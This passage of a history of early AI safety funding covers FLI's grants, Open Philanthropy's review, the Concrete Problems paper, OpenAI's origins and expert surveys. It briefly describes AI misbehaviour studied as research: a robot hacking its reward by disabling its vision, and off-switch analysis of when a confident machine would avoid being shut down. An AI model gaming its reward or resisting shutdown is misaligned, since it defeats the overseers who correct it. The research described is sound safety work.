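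That left about $4 million of the pledge. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) planned to spend it on whichever areas turned out to be most promising, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. In its second call, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (December 2017), FLI gave a somewhat different reason for its choice of topic, observing that new funders had entered the field but many concentrated on fairly short-term issues. It therefore limited the round to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks.

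This round was smaller and harder to get into. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records 181 applicants who asked for $47 million and ten winners who shared $2 million. The largest awards, $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe for research on AI governance and Marcus Hutter for a mathematical study of how to control a very general AI. Conn's *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (2018) described both rounds as part of Musk's original $10 million.

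The published grants from the two rounds leave between $2 million and about $2.7 million of Musk's $10 million unaccounted for. If the first round used the full $6 million of his money, the two rounds used $8 million. If the first round cost $6.5 million and Open Philanthropy paid $1,186,000 of that, Musk's share of both rounds was about $7.3 million.

Musk seems to have paid in full. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Musk Foundation*, a profile that draws on tax records, the foundation gave FLI $10 million in 2015. This is compatible with the yearly limit because FLI made its grants through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and such a fund can receive a gift all at once and pay it out over several years. The roughly $2 million unaccounted for may have gone to running the program or to later work. Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year*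 (2022) reported another $4 million from the Musk Foundation to FLI, apparently in 2021. This was probably a separate gift and not the $4 million FLI held back in 2015, since FLI had already spent half of that money by then.

### What some of the grants were for

The largest award by far was $1.5 million, the most the call allowed, for a joint centre on AI policy of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, under Bostrom. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the grant would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI. The grant was more than the institute's annual budget and made up 22 per cent of the round.

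Russell received $342,727, the largest project grant, to develop the idea he had favoured in San Juan, that a machine should learn what people want by watching them. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, described the first results. Russell's group at Berkeley defined a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot both score points for what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The older method assumes that the person simply does the task as well as possible while the machine watches. The group proved that this is not always the best way to play, because a person who knows that the robot is learning may do better by teaching it, even if the task takes longer.

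The group then used a similar game to study off-switches, which had come up in the research priorities document as the problem of corrigibility. The robot can either carry out a plan at once or announce it first, giving the person a chance to switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 points to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 points on average. If the robot announces the plan first, and the person allows it only when it is good, the average is 0.6 × 10, or 6 points, so the robot does better by letting the person switch it off.

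The benefit of asking depends on the robot's uncertainty and the person's judgement. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by asking, and loses if the person might stop it by mistake. If the person chooses wrongly a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 6 − 10e points in this example, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 40 per cent. So the result gives a reason to build machines that are uncertain about their goals, but it does not cover a machine that has become confident in the wrong goal.

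Russell also taught a graduate course that drew about 20 doctoral students, who kept meeting weekly to discuss the subject. In summer 2016, Open Philanthropy gave Russell more than $5.5 million for a new Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, about sixteen times as much as the FLI grant. How much the earlier grant contributed to this is hard to say, but Russell could show a funder that there were students and publishable problems.

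Evans, by then at Oxford, received $227,212 to work on how a machine could learn from people who make mistakes. Someone who drives home by a slow road may not know about the fast one, but a program that assumes people plan perfectly would conclude that the driver prefers the slow road. Evans wanted algorithms that allow for ignorance, procrastination and impulse, and planned to compare what the algorithms inferred with what people said about their preferences. FLI gave Evans another $225,000 in 2018 for a different project.

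Christiano asked for much less. His $50,000 was for a system that does what its operator would have done if involved. An assistant that pays bills, for instance, would predict which payments its owner would have approved, instead of asking about each one or pursuing its own goal. Christiano named two problems. The system may wrongly predict what the operator would do, and the operator may not understand the decision well enough for the prediction to be worth following. The second problem gets worse as machines become more capable.

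MIRI received $250,000 for Fallenstein's project, which was the most openly concerned with superintelligence. The plan was to build simple mathematical models of the problems a very capable system would raise, such as how to make a machine corrigible. MIRI compared this to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's derivation of the rocket equation in 1903, long before anyone could build a rocket for space. FLI also gave $36,750 to Ramana Kumar at Cambridge to implement some of the proposed ways for a machine to trust its successor's proofs. Another $196,650 went to Bas Steunebrink at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, who thought proofs were the wrong tool because they rest on assumptions that do not describe the real world and run into the self-trust problem. He proposed that a machine should make small, reversible changes to itself and keep those that work in practice. It was sensible to fund both approaches because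 nobody knew what advanced AI would look like.

Roff, at the University of Denver, received $136,918 to study what "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons should mean. The phrase was already common in arguments for a ban, but a ban needs a definition that governments could apply to actual weapons.

One of the smallest awards, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, a project at MIRI that studied when human-level AI might arrive and what would follow. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Grace surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and published the results with Evans and others in 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The grant probably covered some of that work, which would make it very good value, because the survey became one of the most widely cited sources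 on what AI researchers expect.

### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy published a review about eighteen months after the projects began. It is the best available assessment of the program as a whole, but it is not independent. Open Philanthropy had paid for part of the program, and most of the judgements came from Daniel Dewey, who had helped to write the research priorities document and run the grant competition before joining Open Philanthropy. FLI's staff read the review before it was published. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) had also disclosed other ties. For example, one applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy, and the head of MIRI shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.

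Dewey thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they probably would not have happened without the competition. Dewey had not looked at any project in depth and had low confidence in these judgements.

The review was less favourable about much of the rest. Open Philanthropy would probably not have wanted to fund the six projects on policy and strategy, and thought that at least some of them might have happened anyway. It thought the same of eight grants to people and organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money, and judged the recipients "somewhat likely" to have pursued similar projects without FLI. Two more grants went to the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer program, both of which Open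 Philanthropy later funded directly. The groups covered by the review make up at most 29 of the 37 projects, so at least eight received no published verdict. Open Philanthropy did not name most of the projects it judged, to avoid harming anyone's reputation, so outsiders cannot check its judgements.

Open Philanthropy also reviewed what its own contribution had funded. About eight projects had been below the cut-off before it offered to contribute. At the average project grant of about $149,000, eight projects would cost $1.19 million, almost exactly what Open Philanthropy gave. Judging by the researchers' own first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. In 2015, Open Philanthropy had thought FLI very unlikely to fund these projects without the extra money. By the time of the review it was less sure, because FLI might have cut other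 grants to fund them.

By FLI's count, the whole program had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers, and the researchers had organised or attended 87 workshops. These numbers measure activity and are little evidence of progress on safety, since attending a workshop was enough for it to count. One paper listed under Russell's grant is about a faster way for a program to search through possible moves. This was within the terms of the grant, which covered machines with limited computing power, but a project unrelated to safety could have produced a similar paper.

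Open Philanthropy's main worry was that researchers might describe their existing work as safety research and then carry on as before. It had become "somewhat more concerned" about this. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had foreseen the problem. Its guide for applicants, *An International Request for Proposals*, called the practice "fishing for money" and promised not to fund such proposals, or to renew any that were funded by mistake. The rule was hard to enforce because FLI also accepted near-term work that might be a first step towards something more important. A researcher who already studied how to verify software could honestly describe that work as such a step.

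The small budgets made real changes of direction less likely. Many projects were to run for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy noted was less than the cost of one graduate student. FLI had advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and three winning bids were for between $98,000 and $100,000. FLI also limited overhead, the share a university takes for its general costs, to 15 per cent. A professor with other sources of money had little reason to write a 15-page proposal on these terms.

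Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy never learned why, but suspected in 2015 that the small budgets were partly responsible, and that this might help explain why the winners included so little deep learning. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks. Fuxin Li at Georgia Tech received $121,642 for that project, which was to work on predicting when such a network will be wrong.

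## What changed in AI research afterwards

AI safety became a much more respectable subject in the two years after the conference. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* calls the period from 2013 to 2022 the "mainstreaming" of the field, and lists the conference, the open letter and the founding of OpenAI together under 2015. But the timing alone doesn't show that the conference caused the change. There is good evidence in only a few cases that someone acted because of the conference, or because of the letter and grants that followed.

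### Workshops and government funders

In December 2015, the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored a symposium on the effects of machine learning on society at NIPS, one of the field's two main conferences. The institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015) thanks "Adrian, Michael and Murray" for their work on it, almost certainly Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan, who had all attended the Puerto Rico conference. The symposium was therefore closely linked to that conference, but its discussion was nearer to the short-term half of the research priorities than to superintelligence. The speakers disagreed about interpretability, which is roughly whether people can understand how a program reached its answer. LeCun pointed out that even decision trees, which are reputed to be transparent, are not always so. Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist,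 wanted a clearer definition before anyone drew conclusions.

The following summer, Steinhardt ran a workshop at ICML, the other main conference, with funding from the grant program. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped build the field, though Steinhardt was also one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Records confirm the funding but don't establish whether the workshop would have happened without it.

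The National Science Foundation (NSF) provides better evidence of influence because the person who acted had not attended the conference. According to Open Philanthropy, Hector Munoz-Avila, an NSF program director, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's request for proposals in an NSF call for research on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. The letter therefore had some influence on a funder that FLI had not expected to share its interests. However, this was only one call, and the account is second-hand. Open Philanthropy also did not know whether FLI's grant competition had contributed to Munoz-Avila's decision to contact Russell.

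The evidence of influence is much weaker for the Pentagon's DARPA, which started a program on "explainable" AI. Open Philanthropy suggested that the program might be related to the interest and press around FLI's competition, but had no specific information about a connection. The suggestion is fairly weak, because machine learning researchers were already debating interpretability for their own reasons, and the military has an obvious reason to want to know why an AI system picked a target.

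### Concrete problems

The most influential paper of the period appeared in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways in which a machine learning system could cause an accident, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
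| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone because it can't ask people about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Use office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Most of these resemble problems in the research priorities document, whose robot vacuum cleaner also had a badly chosen reward. The main difference is that Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments that a student with a computer could start immediately. For side effects, they began with the obvious fix, a penalty for knocking over the vase, but a designer can't list every other object the robot might damage. Penalizing any change from the room's starting state is worse in one respect, because the robot will then try to stop people from changing the room too. A better penalty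 compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that stops moving while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, two of whom, Christiano and Steinhardt, had attended the San Juan conference. Christiano's FLI grant supported his work on the paper. Amodei had not attended but had helped to choose the grant winners. Of the nine people thanked for detailed feedback, four are in the conference photograph (Legg, Sutskever, Krakovna and Laurent Orseau) and a fifth, Norvig, was on the organising committee. The paper also discusses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the game that Russell's group had developed with FLI money, as one approach to side effects.

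This shows that the same people were involved and that FLI paid for part of the work, but not that the conference caused the paper. Christiano and Steinhardt were already interested in the subject, which is probably why they were invited. Three of the other authors worked at Google Brain, a research group that could pay its own staff to write such a paper. Amodei and colleagues said the subject was timely mainly because reinforcement learning was progressing and AI systems were becoming more autonomous. They mentioned the open letter and the research priorities document only briefly, in a section on related efforts.

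*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also avoided focusing on superintelligence. It argued that discussing extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and that it was usually more productive to discuss practical problems with modern methods. The paper therefore helped make accidents, rather than AI risk as a whole, a mainstream research subject. In 2024, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* still called the original paper's categories a commonly cited taxonomy, but argued from real cases that they left out important parts of the problem.

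### OpenAI

OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, was announced in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. According to the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI Announced*, Musk and the investor Sam Altman were its co-chairs, Sutskever was its research director, Bengio was an adviser, and its backers had committed $1 billion. Musk and Sutskever had both been at the conference in San Juan eleven months earlier, though their attendance doesn't establish that the company grew out of it.

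Documents from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI suggest that the company had other origins. In June 2015, Altman sent Musk a five-part plan for a laboratory that would "create the first general AI" and treat safety as "a first-class requirement", according to The Verge's *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026). Altman is on neither of the San Juan lists. In April 2026, Musk instead told the jury that OpenAI exists because Larry Page of Google had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) had placed the quarrel at a party, with guests gathering to listen, and quoted Musk calling the insult "the last straw". Neither Roytburg nor Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*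 reports him mentioning San Juan.

Musk's account deserves some caution. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages, and saying he founded OpenAI to protect humanity would help his case. Axios reports that OpenAI's lawyer implied that Musk's worries grew sharper whenever somebody else was in charge. The verdict doesn't settle the matter, because the jury found in May 2026 only that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. His concern about AI clearly predated the conference, though. In *The control key* (2023), Hassabis recalls adding AI to Musk's list of threats to humanity after they met in 2012.

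The argument that OpenAI originated in San Juan is based on who attended the conference. Spending three days in the same hotel may have helped Musk recruit Sutskever, but the documents and testimony cited here contain no statement that it did.

### Other explanations

Progress in deep learning is the strongest rival explanation for the wider change. Selman himself said in San Juan that it was why many AI researchers had come to take the issue more seriously. If he was right, much of the change came before the conference. Deep learning also explains why safety research on learning systems spread more easily than MIRI's work on machines that prove theorems about their successors.

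Musk was already recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before the conference, and Amodei and colleagues cite it for the extreme scenarios they wanted to set aside. The book probably explains the public argument about AI better than the conference does, but it is a worse explanation for what happened at NIPS or the NSF, where FLI's letter and organisers were directly involved.

Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 also gave a company that wanted to build general AI access to far more money and computing power than a start-up could raise. Roytburg writes that Musk and Altman spent weeks discussing their fear of AI falling into the hands of profit-seeking giants, "namely Google". That fear explains the founding of OpenAI much more directly than the Puerto Rico conference does, which DeepMind's founders helped organise.

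Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to Timelines Wiki. The OpenAI grant was more than four times the size of all 37 grants in FLI's first round combined. The conference may have contributed to these decisions, since Lempel attended and Open Philanthropy then worked with FLI on the first-round grants. But Lempel had already been studying global catastrophic risks for GiveWell, and Open Philanthropy might well have reached the same view a little later without it.

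These explanations could all be true. Some people were already worried by the book or by the progress in AI, and the conference was perhaps most useful in giving them a research agenda and a small amount of money to work on the problem.

### The doubters

Some prominent people remained unimpressed. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that a better comparison would be a project to move the human race to Mars without working out what anyone would breathe there. They disagreed mostly about timing. Ng is right that there are better things to do if human-level AI is centuries away, but his comparison assumes that it is. Russell had claimed only that nobody could rule out a breakthrough sooner.

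The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the Washington think tank led by Atkinson, objected to the effect on public opinion. In January 2016 it gave its annual "Luddite Award" to people who warned of an AI apocalypse. Russell and Tegmark had earlier replied to Atkinson that they wanted AI research to continue. That reply was consistent with the 2015 letter but is much less consistent with FLI's later campaigns.

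Etzioni had signed the letter, but in September 2016 he argued in MIT Technology Review that most experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. The two positions were consistent, since signing the letter had only meant supporting research. Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that the danger did not depend on superintelligence being close. In a passage quoted by Timelines Wiki, they said it came from the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of using an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its goals.

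Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk given to web developers in Zagreb, disputes Bostrom's argument. It opens with Tallinn's example of the physicists who asked whether an atomic bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. The speaker pointed out that they could trust their answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. There are no such laws for minds, which is an equally fair reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster and of safety.

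The talk also lists six premises that Bostrom's conclusion depends on, the last of which is that an AI would want to redesign itself and could do so very quickly. Someone who rejects this last premise has a good reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. But most of the 2015 research agenda does not depend on it, because a robot can exploit a badly chosen reward without redesigning itself.

### What AI researchers think

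Surveys are the best evidence about the field as a whole. Grace, who attended the conference and whose project received an FLI grant, has led the largest series, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2016 round went to researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 replied. Their median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". About 48 per cent wanted society to give higher priority to research on reducing the risks of AI.

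By 2022, when 738 researchers replied, the median estimate of the danger was still 5 per cent, but 69 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the third round, held in October 2023, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The median was again 5 per cent, and about 70 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. Over seven years, the median estimate hardly moved, while support for giving safety research more priority grew by about 20 percentage points, nearly all of it before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

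This pattern resembles support for the open letter, which many people signed without agreeing about superintelligence. The pattern can't show that the letter caused the change. The first round took place more than a year after San Juan, so there is no round from before the conference to compare it with, and much else happened between 2016 and 2022.

A median can also obscure a worried minority. In 2023, 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Another question in that round asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent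 and a mean of 16.2 per cent among the 1,321 people who answered. The mean was higher because some respondents gave very high numbers.

Critics have asked whether the respondents are typical. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she had ignored her own invitation. She suspected that the replies came disproportionately from junior people and people keen to be heard. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Because they could look up traits like seniority but not opinions, their check is less reassuring about whether the respondents' opinions were typical.

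A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers gives a different impression. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam wrote that the results "suggest not". This can be consistent with Grace's figures, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and still worry more about existing problems such as disinformation or surveillance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about it.

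The newest survey asked a different group a different question. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of AI experts for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030:

| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
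|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. These figures can't extend Grace's series, because they leave out disempowerment, include disasters well short of extinction, and come from a standing panel. But they show that experts who assume rapid progress no longer treat the risk as remote.

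### From research to prohibition

FLI held its next big AI meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years before. According to Sam Harris' *Superintelligence* (2017), the main panel had nearly the same title as the contentious session in San Juan and many of the same people, including Musk, Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn, joined by Hassabis and Russell. This time the participants agreed on principles for behaviour as well as research. One principle, reprinted in 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017), is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

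According to KTVU, OpenAI researcher Josh Achiam testified about a staff meeting in February 2018 at which Musk explained his departure. Achiam understood Musk to want to build general AI very fast, before someone else did it badly. When Achiam objected that this was unsafe, Musk called him a "jackass". Achiam was not a neutral witness, since he had a stake in OpenAI worth over $50 million, but his colleagues remembered the insult and gave him a trophy for it.

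FLI returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019 for a meeting on artificial general intelligence, and its demands grew after that. In March 2023, it published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk, Russell and Bengio signed. In October 2025, FLI called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Russell, Bengio and Hinton signed. Fewer people at AI companies signed these two letters than the 2015 one, which is not surprising, since FLI was now asking companies to stop work their investors were funding, rather than asking researchers to add to their work.

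Many of the conference's attendees still agree that the danger is serious. In May 2023, Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Sutskever signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Bengio, who had signed the 2015 letter, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent in 2023, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The attendees disagree about whether to build the systems anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Christiano founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, in 2021. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start the company Safe Superintelligence, and Amodei, once a reviewer for the FLI grants, runs Anthropic.

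Musk started the AI company xAI in 2023, the year he signed the pause letter. Axios reports that at the trial in 2026, he said the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that xAI is for-profit. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Musk says he is taking part in the AI race because it would go on without him. Any one company can truthfully say this, so the paper argues that only an agreement among all the relevant governments and companies could stop the race.

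Hassabis said in September 2026 that he expects general AI within a few years. He was speaking at a summit in Scotland where King Charles warned AI executives of existential dangers. *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reports that the summit produced no commitments.
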